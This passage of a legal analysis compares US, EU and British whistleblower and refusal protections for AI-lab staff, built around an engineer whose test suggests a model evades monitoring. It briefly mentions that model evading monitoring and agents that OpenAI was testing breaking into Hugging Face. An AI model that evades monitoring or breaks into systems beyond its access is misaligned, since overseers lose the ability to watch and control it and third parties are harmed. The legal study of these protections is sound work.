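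Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that an employer could use any token response as a defense. This slightly overstates the burden, because a worker would need only a reasonable belief on each point. But the phrase may also exclude the first warning of a danger from the definition, because a company can't have failed to respond to a danger that nobody there knew about.

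According to the same analysis, the bill also doesn't protect a worker who refuses an order, and it covers only violations of federal law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California law.

A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. Employers could not use a contract to waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first. The worker would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days.

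The bill's time limits could mislead workers. As Gitau and colleagues read the bill, a worker could sue up to six years after the retaliation or three years after learning the key facts, whichever is later, with a maximum of ten years. But the worker must first complain to the Secretary within 90 days, under procedures borrowed from aviation whistleblower law. Unless Congress or the courts clarify the point, someone who relied on the longer period could lose the claim before reaching a judge.

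The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not appear to have been enacted. PolicySoup's page on the Senate version lists it as still in committee, with no recorded activity there. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the bill in August 2026. The Great American AI Act, a broader proposal, draws on earlier bipartisan bills, including for whistleblower protection.

### The European Union

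The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects people who had "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true when they reported it and that it concerned an area of EU law the directive covers. They don't lose protection for an honest and reasonable mistake, and their motives don't matter. They can also report breaches that have not yet happened but are very likely to.

Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a "breach" can be a violation of a covered rule or conduct that complies with the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Danger alone doesn't count as a breach. Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to reports of infringements of that act.

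The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, opened an online tool for confidential and anonymous reports in November 2025. Staff could therefore report violations of the AI Act through an official channel about eight months before the directive expressly protected them for doing so. A report that also concerned an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection, could qualify for protection sooner.

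Once protection applies, workers have a lighter burden of proof under the directive than under American law. They have to show only that they made a report and suffered harm at work. The law then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had other, justified grounds. Workers rely on the national law that puts the directive into effect, so an engineer in Paris would sue under French law. An engineer employed in San Francisco probably couldn't use these protections, even if the company sells its model in Europe.

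### Britain

Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker's disclosure qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and "tends to show" one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. These include a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, a crime, and a breach of a legal obligation.

In *Babula v. Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal settled that a worker's belief can be reasonable even when the worker is mistaken about the law. Babula taught at the college and reported that his predecessor had made inflammatory remarks to students. He believed this was the crime of inciting racial hatred, but the remarks concerned religion, and inciting religious hatred was not yet an offense. A tribunal threw out his claim, and the Court of Appeal restored it. The same rule would apply to an AI engineer who wrongly but reasonably thinks that a safety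 law applies.

The word "likely" may cause more difficulty. In *Kraus v. Penna* (2003), a case about breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as "more probable than not". *Babula* rejected another part of that ruling. If courts applied the same meaning to danger, an employer could argue that a small chance of catastrophe is not enough. The worker's best answer is that the act's test is whether someone is likely to be endangered, and people can be in danger even if they will probably not be harmed.

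The standard also depends on who receives the report. A reasonable belief is enough for a report to the employer. For a report to an official regulator, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that regulator's field. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so an engineer would have to find a regulator whose field covers the particular harm. Workers no longer have to act in good faith to be protected, but a tribunal can reduce their compensation by up to 25 percent if they did not.

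Causation is harder to prove in Britain than in California. In Britain, a dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the main reason for it, whereas an American worker usually needs to show only that the disclosure contributed.

### The engineer's report under each law

Suppose the engineer in the running example reports the disputed test result to a senior manager or an authority. The colleague's disagreement doesn't defeat the engineer's claim under any of these laws, provided the engineer has considered the objection and still has sound reasons. The outcome depends more on whether the engineer can identify a broken rule than on the disagreement.

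| Law | Report of a danger alone | Report of a suspected violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Not protected | Protected at a public company, if the violation is a listed kind of fraud |
| California, Section 1102.5(b) | Not protected | Protected for any employee |
| California, SB 53 | Protected for covered employees, if the risk is catastrophic | Protected for covered employees who report a breach of SB 53 |
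| New York, Section 740 | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Protected for federal law only |
| EU directive | Not protected | Protected if the AI Act or another covered law applies |
| Britain | Protected if someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered | Protected |

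In California, the engineer's best approach may be to look for a violation in the company's response. If the model evaded monitoring during ordinary operation and this materially increased catastrophic risk, the company probably must report it as a critical safety incident. If the company fails to do so within 15 days, any employee can tell the authorities about that failure. But if the evasion appeared in a test designed to provoke it, it does not count as an incident under the act. The engineer could still check whether the company's published framework requires it to pause or investigate after such a result. If it does and the company is a large developer, the manager's instruction to proceed may be a violation.

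Under European law, the answer depends on timing, because the engineer's model is still in training. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring the results of an assessment could plausibly be a breach. However, the act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which favors the engineer, but courts have not yet settled the question.

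The rules differ most sharply within the United States. Suppose a company has offices in San Francisco and New York, and an engineer in each reports the same result to a senior manager. Neither engineer works on safety or can identify a broken rule. The New York engineer is protected if the danger is substantial and specific and the belief is reasonable. The San Francisco engineer has no clear protection under either California section, however strong the evidence, unless a court reads "covered employee" broadly.

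## May staff take the matter to outside evaluators, the press or the public?

An employee with a well-founded belief can still lose protection by telling the wrong person. Most US statutes for private-sector workers, including SB 53 and Section 1102.5, list managers and officials as recipients, but not journalists or private evaluators. The First Amendment doesn't protect these workers from retaliation by their employers either, because it restricts only the government.

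In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California strictly applied the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's list of who may receive protected disclosures. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, auditors at Boeing, spoke to a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weak controls over the company's financial reporting. Boeing fired them, and they sued under the act. They argued that a news story can alert Congress or a regulator, both of which are on the list. The court disagreed and ruled for Boeing without deciding whether the auditors' concerns were reasonable.

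Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reached a similar conclusion about AI staff after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. He said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organizations (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He thinks there probably shouldn't be one, but adds that this doesn't make the firings right.

There are good reasons to favor officials over reporters. An attorney general can demand more evidence, keep trade secrets confidential and quietly drop a false alarm, while a newspaper can't undo a disclosure once it has published it. Publishing exactly how a model evades monitoring could also help people who want to misuse the model.

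These reasons apply less well to evaluators such as METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents. An evaluator can examine a result in confidence, and may be better than an attorney general's office at judging whether the engineer in the running example or the skeptical colleague is right. A legislature could protect disclosures to evaluators who have been approved by a public agency and have accepted a duty of secrecy. Neither California nor Congress has done so.

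Federal labor law protects non-supervisory staff who act together to improve their own working conditions, including by talking to reporters. A joint protest against a gag clause would probably qualify, since the clause is a term of employment, but a warning that a model endangers the public usually would not.

### What a company can make staff promise

A confidentiality agreement restricts the use of a company's private information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts.

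OpenAI's exit agreements required departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Those who refused risked losing their vested stock, which would normally be theirs to keep.

Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting, refused to sign when he left in 2024, risking stock that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Those who had signed, possibly more than 500 people, could not discuss the terms, so outsiders knew nothing of them until he described his refusal online that May. Vox published an investigation on May 17. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested stock. OpenAI later dropped the non-disparagement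 clause from its standard agreement and released former staff from it, unless the clause was mutual.

OpenAI backed down because of publicity. No court ruled on the agreements, so another developer could still try similar terms. Kokotajlo also remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He could tell the public he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he could not safely publish its internal test results.

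In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organization that has relevant expertise;
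- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The letter's fourth request is the most contentious, though the signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and pointed to its anonymous hotline. A company-run hotline meets only part of the second request and none of the fourth.

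Two of the signatories, Saunders and Kokotajlo, soon backed a narrower rule. In August 2024, their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* urged California to adopt SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill. They had praised it for protecting intellectual property by covering "only" disclosures to government officials. Their support for this limit was probably a political compromise, since their earlier letter had defended public warnings, which the bill would not have protected.

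### Which promises the law overrides

Some confidentiality terms cannot be enforced against a whistleblower. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible breach of securities law. This expressly includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards.

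In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers relied on federal whistleblower law when they complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. AIWI found no public record that the agency acted in response. That law would help an engineer tell the SEC that a developer had misled investors about safety tests, but not send the same information to METR or a newspaper.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 provides a separate immunity (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). It protects a person from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers court filings made under seal (kept from public view). Contractors and consultants qualify too.

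The act does not excuse a worker for breaking into files they had no right to open. Its wording covers trade secret claims but not claims for breach of contract, although a court may refuse on other grounds to enforce a contract against a whistleblower. The act protects reports of suspected violations of law, so an engineer who fears that a lawful model is dangerous may have no immunity, even when speaking privately to the state Attorney General.

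SB 53 bars frontier developers from using a contract or policy to prevent a protected disclosure. A covered employee with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophic risk can report it to the Attorney General despite a confidentiality agreement. California also requires exit agreements with a non-disparagement clause to include a statement that workers may discuss conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. Neither rule lets an engineer publish evidence of a danger that involves no unlawful conduct.

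### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

British staff at Google DeepMind demanded release from similar restrictions in November 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had left the company in October over its military work and criticized it publicly, although her contract barred her for life from doing so. Breese (2026) reports in *‘Nice face of the devil’* that she had been prepared to lose her job but found the risk of Google suing her "different".

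Her case led colleagues to check their own contracts. Dozens joined an internal discussion, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. A Google executive told staff that the company does not enforce the clause against former employees. Google has removed the post-employment restriction from new contracts, but IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that existing contracts remain unchanged.

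Staff want Google to amend those too. One anonymous employee quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) said that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". This objection seems fair. An English court might well hold Google to its assurance if a former employee had relied on it, but few people would want to test this against a company of Google's size.

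British law already overrides part of the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. But a disclosure to the press is harder to protect. It qualifies only if the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true, does not act for personal gain, and acts reasonably in going to the press. The worker must also have already raised the matter with the employer or a regulator, or have grounds to fear retaliation or a cover-up. That last condition does not apply if the wrongdoing or danger is "exceptionally serious", as a credible risk of mass casualties surely would be.

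That protection does not cover general criticism. If a researcher says only that Google should not do military work, the clause may still apply, and the researcher's main protection is Google's assurance.

### What happens when a worker takes documents

Evidence makes a warning more credible, but copying it can give the employer a separate reason to fire the worker. Two American sex discrimination cases set out how courts weigh the worker's need for evidence against the employer's right to confidentiality.

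Kathleen Niswander, an employee of the Cincinnati Insurance Company, had joined a class action over unequal pay. She sent her lawyers confidential claim files. PLANSPONSOR's *Court Upholds Termination after Privacy Violation During Discrimination Litigation* explains that she hoped the files would jog her memory of alleged retaliation. The company fired her in December 2005 for breaking its privacy policy. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against her in 2008 in *Niswander v. The Cincinnati Ins. Co.*, an opinion by Gilman. The files concerned policyholders and had nothing to do with pay, and she could have written notes from memory.

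Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive at the engineering company Curtiss-Wright, had more relevant evidence. After the company promoted a less experienced man over her, she copied more than 1,800 pages that she could see in the course of her work and gave them to her lawyers. Some contained colleagues' Social Security numbers, and one was the man's performance appraisal. After her lawyers used the appraisal in her lawsuit, the company accused her of theft and fired her. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp.* (Hoens, 2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court reinstated a jury verdict in her favor.

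The courts weighed similar factors, six in *Niswander* and seven in *Quinlan*:

| Subject | *Niswander* | *Quinlan* |
|---|---|---|
| Access | How the employee obtained the documents | How the employee came to have the document |
| Recipient | Who received them | What the employee did with it |
| Content | How confidential they were, and how relevant to the claim | What it contained, and how strong the employer's interest in secrecy was |
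| Company policy | How far the privacy policy reached | Whether the disclosure broke a clear policy |
| Purpose | Why the employee handed them over, including whether the other side had requested them in the lawsuit | Why the employee copied it instead of describing it to a lawyer |
| Alternatives | Whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking the policy | Considered as part of purpose |
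| Disruption | Not a separate factor | Whether its relevance outweighed the disruption to the business |
| Wider effects | Not a separate factor | How the ruling would affect the aims of discrimination law and the rights of both sides |

*Quinlan* gives workers less freedom than the verdict suggests. Fisher Phillips, a firm that represents employers, explains that Curtiss-Wright could lawfully have fired Quinlan for taking the documents, but not for using them in her claim. Justice Albin, who dissented, called this a "hair-splitting distinction". The criticism has some force, because an employer learns of the copying and the use at about the same time and will say the copying was the reason for the firing. A jury then has to decide whether that was the real reason.

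An employee who wins an employment case can still be prosecuted. In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court let the state prosecute a school board clerk who had taken documents to support her own employment claims. She had argued that employers could avoid the *Quinlan* test by calling the police.

Neither *Quinlan* nor *Niswander* binds courts in California, but federal judges there have also asked whether the worker took more than was reasonable. BofI, a San Diego bank, sued its former internal auditor Charles Erhart for taking confidential files, and in 2017 a judge let him argue that public policy protected him as a whistleblower. Under any of these approaches, copying one alarming test report is much easier to defend than downloading a whole folder.

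An employee's safest choice is often to copy nothing and tell an official exactly which records to request. California's Attorney General can demand records, as he did in autumn 2026 when he issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena over cybersecurity risks.

### When European law protects going public

Article 15 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive expressly protects public disclosure, which includes telling the press. It offers several routes, and a worker needs only one:

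- The worker reported to an authority, with or without telling the employer first, and saw no appropriate action within the time limit. This is usually three months, or up to six for an authority in complex cases.
- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because of a risk of irreversible damage.
- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, perhaps because it is colluding with the company, or that reporting to it would bring retaliation.

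Article 15's reference to irreversible damage could cover a warning about an AI system that its developer may soon be unable to control. A worker who meets the article's conditions is also protected from confidentiality and trade secret claims, if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No contract can waive these rights. But the directive still requires a breach, so danger alone does not qualify a worker for protection.

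The European Court of Human Rights is more flexible about lawful conduct. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the prosecutor general's office had dismissed Iacob Guja, a press officer, after he gave a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a prosecution. The court held that Moldova had violated his freedom of expression. It weighed six factors: whether he had another effective channel, the public interest in the information, its authenticity, the harm to the employer, whether he acted in good faith, and the severity of the penalty.

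The court developed this test in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax arrangements of multinational companies, which were legal. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him 1,000 euros. The judges in Strasbourg ruled for Halet by twelve votes to five. They held that the public interest can include conduct that is lawful but objectionable, and even matters that only provoke serious debate about possible harm. They also accepted that employees may be justified in going straight to the press when the problem is their employer's normal, lawful business, since managers are unlikely to act on a complaint about it.

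*Halet* fits many fears about AI better than any of the statutes do, because the dispute is often about whether a lawful way of building models is too dangerous. But the court applies a balancing test, so a worker can't be sure of the result. The court requires whistleblowers to check their information as carefully as circumstances allow, and an engineer who concealed a colleague's doubts about a test would be in a weak position. It weighs harm to third parties as well as to the employer, which would count against publishing instructions that others could misuse. The human rights convention binds governments, so a worker usually has to ask national courts to apply these principles against a private company.

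### The same test results sent to three people

If the engineer in California sends the disputed results to the state Attorney General, California's bans on retaliation apply on their usual terms. The federal immunity covers trade secrets disclosed in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity is doubtful if the engineer fears a danger but doesn't suspect a violation, although a court would probably hesitate to penalize a disclosure that SB 53 protects.

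An engineer who sends the results to METR instead loses most of the legal protection, even with the same belief and evidence. The company could fire the engineer and sue for breach of confidence. It might have no such claim if it had authorized the sharing, so written permission matters more here than strong evidence. The engineer might also ask METR to pass the results confidentially to the Attorney General, and argue that the federal immunity applies because it covers disclosures made to officials "directly or indirectly". That argument is plausible but risky, and the immunity would cover only disclosures about a suspected violation of law. Sending the results to a government evaluator would be safer, since Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency.

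Giving company files to a reporter is the riskiest option for an engineer. California's shield law lets journalists keep a source's name secret, but it does not stop the company from identifying the engineer through its own records. The federal crime of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone economically, which an engineer trying to warn the public may not have, but the California crime does not require that intent. An engineer who told the Attorney General first would keep a retaliation claim based on that report, but the company could argue that it would have fired anyone who gave its files to the press.

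An engineer in Paris would have a better chance of protection for going to the reporter if the results pointed to a breach of the AI Act and an imminent danger. The same engineer might have less protection for confiding in a private evaluator such as METR, because the directive covers only reports to the employer or an authority and disclosures to the public.

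## When may an employee refuse an instruction as unlawful?

A worker who refuses an instruction often needs a stronger legal case than one who reports it. In California and Texas, the instruction generally has to actually be unlawful, so a worker who refuses because of a reasonable mistake can lose their job. New Jersey and New York protect a mistaken refusal if the worker reasonably believed the instruction was unlawful.

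### Refusing to commit a crime

Employers could originally fire at-will employees for refusing to commit a crime. A California appeals court made an exception in 1959, when it let a Teamsters union employee sue over his dismissal for refusing to lie to a legislative committee. The state's Supreme Court built a general rule on that decision in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980). Gordon Tameny, who dealt with independent gas stations for the oil company Arco, alleged that it fired him after 15 years because he would not pressure the stations into an illegal price-fixing scheme. The court held that firing someone for refusing to commit a crime is a tort, a civil wrong that does not depend on the terms of a contract, so an at-will employee can sue and ask for punitive damages.

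A Tameny claim requires a firing that violates a fundamental public policy. California's courts later required the policy to come from a constitution, a statute, or a regulation that carries out a statute. A worker's own moral objection, however serious, does not qualify.

Texas adopted a much narrower rule in *Sabine Pilot Service, Inc. v. Hauck* (1985). Michael Hauck, a deckhand, said his employer fired him for refusing to pump dirty water from the boat's hull overboard. According to a notice on the boat, this was illegal, and the Coast Guard confirmed it when he called. The company said it had fired him for refusing other duties, such as swabbing the deck. The Texas Supreme Court let his claim go to trial, but limited such claims to workers fired for the "sole reason" that they refused to perform an illegal act that carries criminal penalties. A Texan fired partly for missing deadlines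 would lose, whereas under California's whistleblower statute the refusal need only have contributed to the firing.

Both rules would help an engineer whose manager told them to send false test results to a federal agency, because lying to the agency is a crime. Most fears about AI do not involve an order to commit a crime, so employees usually need a broader rule.

### California requires an actual violation

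Section 1102.5(c) of the California Labor Code is broader because it also covers violations that are not crimes. But it protects employees only when they refuse to take part in an activity "that would result in" a violation, and it omits the phrase "reasonable cause to believe", which subdivision (b) uses for reports.

The California Court of Appeal gave full effect to that omission in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019). Patrick Nejadian supervised the approval of septic systems for the county's public health department. After a wildfire destroyed homes, the department let owners rebuild without bringing their old septic systems up to current standards. Nejadian thought this violated the plumbing code and refused to approve some of the plans, so his managers approved them. His next performance review was worse, and he spent years asking for a transfer. A jury awarded him almost $300,000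 on this and a second retaliation claim.

The appeals court reversed the verdict. It held that under subdivision (c), a worker must identify both the activity and the specific law it would violate. The judge must then decide that the activity would violate that law before the jury can consider whether the employer punished the worker for refusing.

Nejadian had mostly testified about "the Code" in general, and his evidence covered only two properties in any detail. The plumbing code let the department grant the minimum necessary exceptions for buildings lost to fire, and he had not shown that his managers exceeded that limit. His lawyer also argued that one approval broke the department's own guidelines on rebuilding after fires. The court answered that guidelines are not statutes, rules or regulations, so refusing to violate them is not protected.

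He might have done better by suing over his report to his managers that their changes violated the county code, because that claim would have required only a reasonable belief. But his lawyers added the whistleblower claim mid-trial, and the judge let the jury consider it only as a refusal. CalChamber points to a 2025 appeals court decision, *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, that protected a worker who was wrong about the law but had reported a suspected violation reasonably and in good faith. An employee who is wrong about the law can therefore be protected for complaining about an order but not for refusing to carry it out.

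An employee who both refuses an instruction and reports it has only partial protection. Telling a manager "I think this breaks the law, and here is why" is a report, but the company will say it fired the employee for not doing the work. If the instruction turns out to be lawful, the company was free to fire the employee for disobeying it.

A Tameny claim may not solve this problem. California courts have accepted reasonable suspicion from workers who reported violations of public policy, but it is less clear that they would accept it from someone who refused an order.

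### New Jersey and New York accept a reasonable mistake

New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 applies the same standard of belief to refusing as to reporting. Its main provision, which appears in the New Jersey Revised Statutes as *Retaliatory action prohibited* (2023), protects an employee who objects to or refuses to take part in a practice that the employee "reasonably believes" is illegal, fraudulent or criminal, or is "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on health, safety, welfare or the environment.

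The New Jersey Supreme Court set out the test in *Dzwonar v. McDevitt* (2003). A worker must show that they reasonably believed the employer's conduct violated a law or a clear public policy, that they objected or refused in a way the act covers, and that they were punished because of it. Several lower courts had protected workers who were mistaken about the facts but not workers who misunderstood the law. The Supreme Court rejected that distinction, quoting an earlier ruling that the act's purpose is "not to make lawyers out of conscientious employees".

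Before a jury hears a claim, the judge must still find a "substantial nexus", or close connection, between the conduct the employee objected to and an identifiable law or policy. Regina Dzwonar's claim failed this test, and she lost the $84,000 a jury had awarded her. She worked for a hotel workers' union and was also an elected member of its board. The union fired her from the paid job after she complained that the board would not read its minutes aloud at members' meetings. She cited a federal law on union members' rights, but the part she mainly relied on forbids unions to treat some members worse than others, and the board's refusal affected all members equally. She also cited the union's bylaws, which the court treated as a contract and not as law.

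A safety complaint can fail in the same way. James Hitesman, a nurse, lost his job after he told health officials and a television station about a rise in infections at his nursing home. He relied on the nursing profession's code of ethics, the employee handbook and the home's statement of residents' rights. In *Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc.* (2014), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that his claim failed because none of these set a standard for how the home should control infectious disease. *Hitesman* would make it hard for an AI researcher to rely on a general professional duty to avoid harm.

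A worker has less to explain when an order is plainly improper. In *Chiofalo v. State* (2019), a state police sergeant had two documents praising officers who were under investigation for escorting a group of sports cars at high speed. By his account, his commander said of the paperwork, "It does not exist," and he replied that he would not get rid of it. The New Jersey Supreme Court let his claim stand on this point, although he had not named a specific law at trial. It noted that people can often recognize criminal or fraudulent conduct without citing a specific law, but advised workers to identify the law anyway. An engineer whose manager said the same about an alarming test result would have a similar claim in New Jersey.

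In *Lippman v. Ethicon, Inc.* (2015), a case about a doctor at a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, the same court held that the act also covers people whose job is to raise safety concerns. Otherwise, an employer could argue that a safety researcher who objected was only doing their job.

New York moved from California's position to New Jersey's. The older text of Section 740, preserved in the New York Consolidated Laws, protected refusal to take part in a practice "in violation of a law, rule or regulation". The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who refuses to take part in "any such activity". The word "such" refers to the clause on reporting, which covers conduct the employee "reasonably believes" is unlawful. An employer could argue that "such activity" still means conduct that is actually unlawful, but that reading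 would undo much of what the legislature changed.

According to Pospis Law's *First Department Reverses Dismissal of NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim* (2024), an appeals court in Manhattan applied the new standard to an older dispute and held that a trial judge should not have dismissed the case solely because the worker could not prove an actual violation. New York requires employees to tell a supervisor first only if they report to a public body, so an employee who simply refuses an instruction does not have to.

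### A doctor's refusal to work on a disputed drug

Grace Pierce's case is the closest precedent for a researcher who thinks a lawful AI project is unsafe. Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. In 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing liquid loperamide, a diarrhea treatment, for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The whole team agreed at first that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months, but in March everyone except Pierce agreed to go ahead with the original, apparently at the request of the marketing division.

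Pierce told her supervisor that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. By her account, he told her at a later meeting that she lacked competence and could not expect promotion. She resigned the next day and sued. The case had not gone to trial, so the courts assumed that Ortho had ended her employment because of the dispute.

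The New Jersey Supreme Court created the state's version of the Tameny rule in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), but held that Pierce's claim did not meet it. Under the rule, an employer may not fire someone for refusing to violate a "clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate can come from legislation, regulations or court decisions, and sometimes from a professional code of ethics. The court found the Hippocratic oath's promise to do no harm too general to forbid laboratory work that involved no patients. Nobody was yet at risk, because Ortho could not test the drug on people until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed its plans.

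The court gave as much weight to Pierce's own description of the danger. She testified that she did not know whether the formula was unsafe, only that saccharin was controversial, and she accepted that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. Her lawyer did not plan to call experts to prove harm. The majority concluded that this was a difference of medical opinion, and predicted "chaos" if a single doctor's conscience could decide whether a research project continued. Under the ruling, Pierce could refuse the work but was not protected from being fired for it.

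That prediction seems exaggerated. Pierce's refusal did not stop the project, and Ortho had already reassigned her when she resigned. To protect her job, the company would have had to find her other work, which it had offered to do, but it would not have had to abandon the drug. Justice Pashman, who dissented, also thought the majority had stopped looking for a clear mandate too soon. He quoted four codes of medical ethics, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the Nuremberg Code, which tell doctors not to experiment on people when the risks are unjustified. He would have let a jury hear her case. The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on those codes.

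Much of this applies to AI. A researcher who refuses to train a model because its safety is uncertain is also objecting to legal research at an early stage, often against the views of equally qualified colleagues. AI researchers have no licensing board, and no code of ethics as established as medicine's. The decision does not bind courts outside New Jersey, but California courts would probably reach the same result because they require public policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation.

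The comparison is weaker where the court relied on the FDA. No American regulator has to approve an AI model before a company trains it, so a judge could not assume that someone else would catch the problem in time. The research stage can also cause harm, as it did when agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. A researcher who could show that the training or testing itself endangered people would have a better argument than Pierce had. But a court might reason that lawmakers had chosen not to restrict the work, leaving the researcher with no clear mandate to cite.

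Pierce would have a better chance under the New Jersey act, passed six years after she lost, but she could still lose. She would have to show only that she reasonably believed the project violated a public policy, not that it did. The federal government's removal of saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000 would not count against her. But she would still have to identify a policy that set a standard for Ortho's research. The codes cited in Pashman's dissent might be enough, though a court could object that they concern experiments on people, which had not begun.

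Scientists have won under the act when the hazard was well established. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corp.* (1998), New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a company toxicologist who had warned managers of Mobil's Japanese affiliate that their gasoline contained too much benzene, a known carcinogen. The court said the act covers conduct that employees reasonably believe is unlawful or "indisputably dangerous". An AI researcher would have trouble meeting the "indisputably dangerous" standard, because experts disagree about how dangerous the most advanced models are.

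### Refusing to breach a published safety framework

SB 53 can give the engineer in the running example the specific rule that Pierce lacked. Suppose the engineer refuses to keep training the model because the company's published framework calls for a pause. If the company is a large developer, ignoring the framework violates SB 53, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. The engineer therefore avoids one of Nejadian's problems, which was that the county's guidelines had no legal force of their own. At a smaller company, the framework is only an internal policy, and Section 1102.5(c) would not protect a refusal to breach it.

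Even at a large developer, protection depends on exactly what the framework requires. It might require training to stop whenever a test indicates that a model is evading monitoring, and allow it to resume only after a safety committee has reviewed the result. Because the result itself triggers the pause, continuing before the committee meets would be a violation even if the skeptical colleague later proves that the test was faulty, and the engineer would have a strong claim.

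If the framework requires a pause only when a model can evade monitoring, there is a violation only if the engineer is right that the model can do so. If the colleague is right instead, Section 1102.5(c) does not protect the engineer, however careful the engineer's analysis was. It is also unclear who would decide. *Nejadian* treated the existence of a violation as a legal question for the judge, but whether a model can evade monitoring is a factual question that would require expert testimony.

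A framework might also let senior executives approve exceptions, much as the plumbing code let Nejadian's department approve old septic systems. The engineer could then be right about the model and still be unable to show a violation. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An engineer might refuse an order based on a version that the company had already replaced.

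In New Jersey and New York, a reasonable mistake about any of these points would not by itself defeat the claim. The New Jersey Employment Law Firm Blog reports that a New Jersey appeals court also protected a school district employee's complaint about an apparent violation of the district's affirmative action policy, which the district had written to comply with a state regulation. A framework written to comply with SB 53 is similar, although courts in either state would first have to accept a California statute as the relevant law. The table assumes that they would. New York's RAISE Act may remove that difficulty in New York once it takes effect.

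| Law | Continuing would breach the framework | The engineer reasonably but wrongly thinks it would |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, *Sabine Pilot* | Not protected, because the breach is not a crime | Not protected |
| California, Section 1102.5(c) | Protected | Not protected |
| New Jersey act | Protected | Protected, if the framework closely relates to the order |
| New York, Section 740 | Protected | Protected |

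In California, the engineer should therefore try to find out whether the breach is real before refusing. An email to the manager could quote the relevant passage of the framework, ask whether the committee has reviewed the result or an executive has approved an exception, and offer to do other work in the meantime. The email would itself be a report under Section 1102.5(b), and a reasonable belief would be enough to protect it. If the manager replies that an executive has approved an exception, and the framework allows one, refusing would probably not be protected.

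## When may an employee refuse work that is lawful but dangerous?

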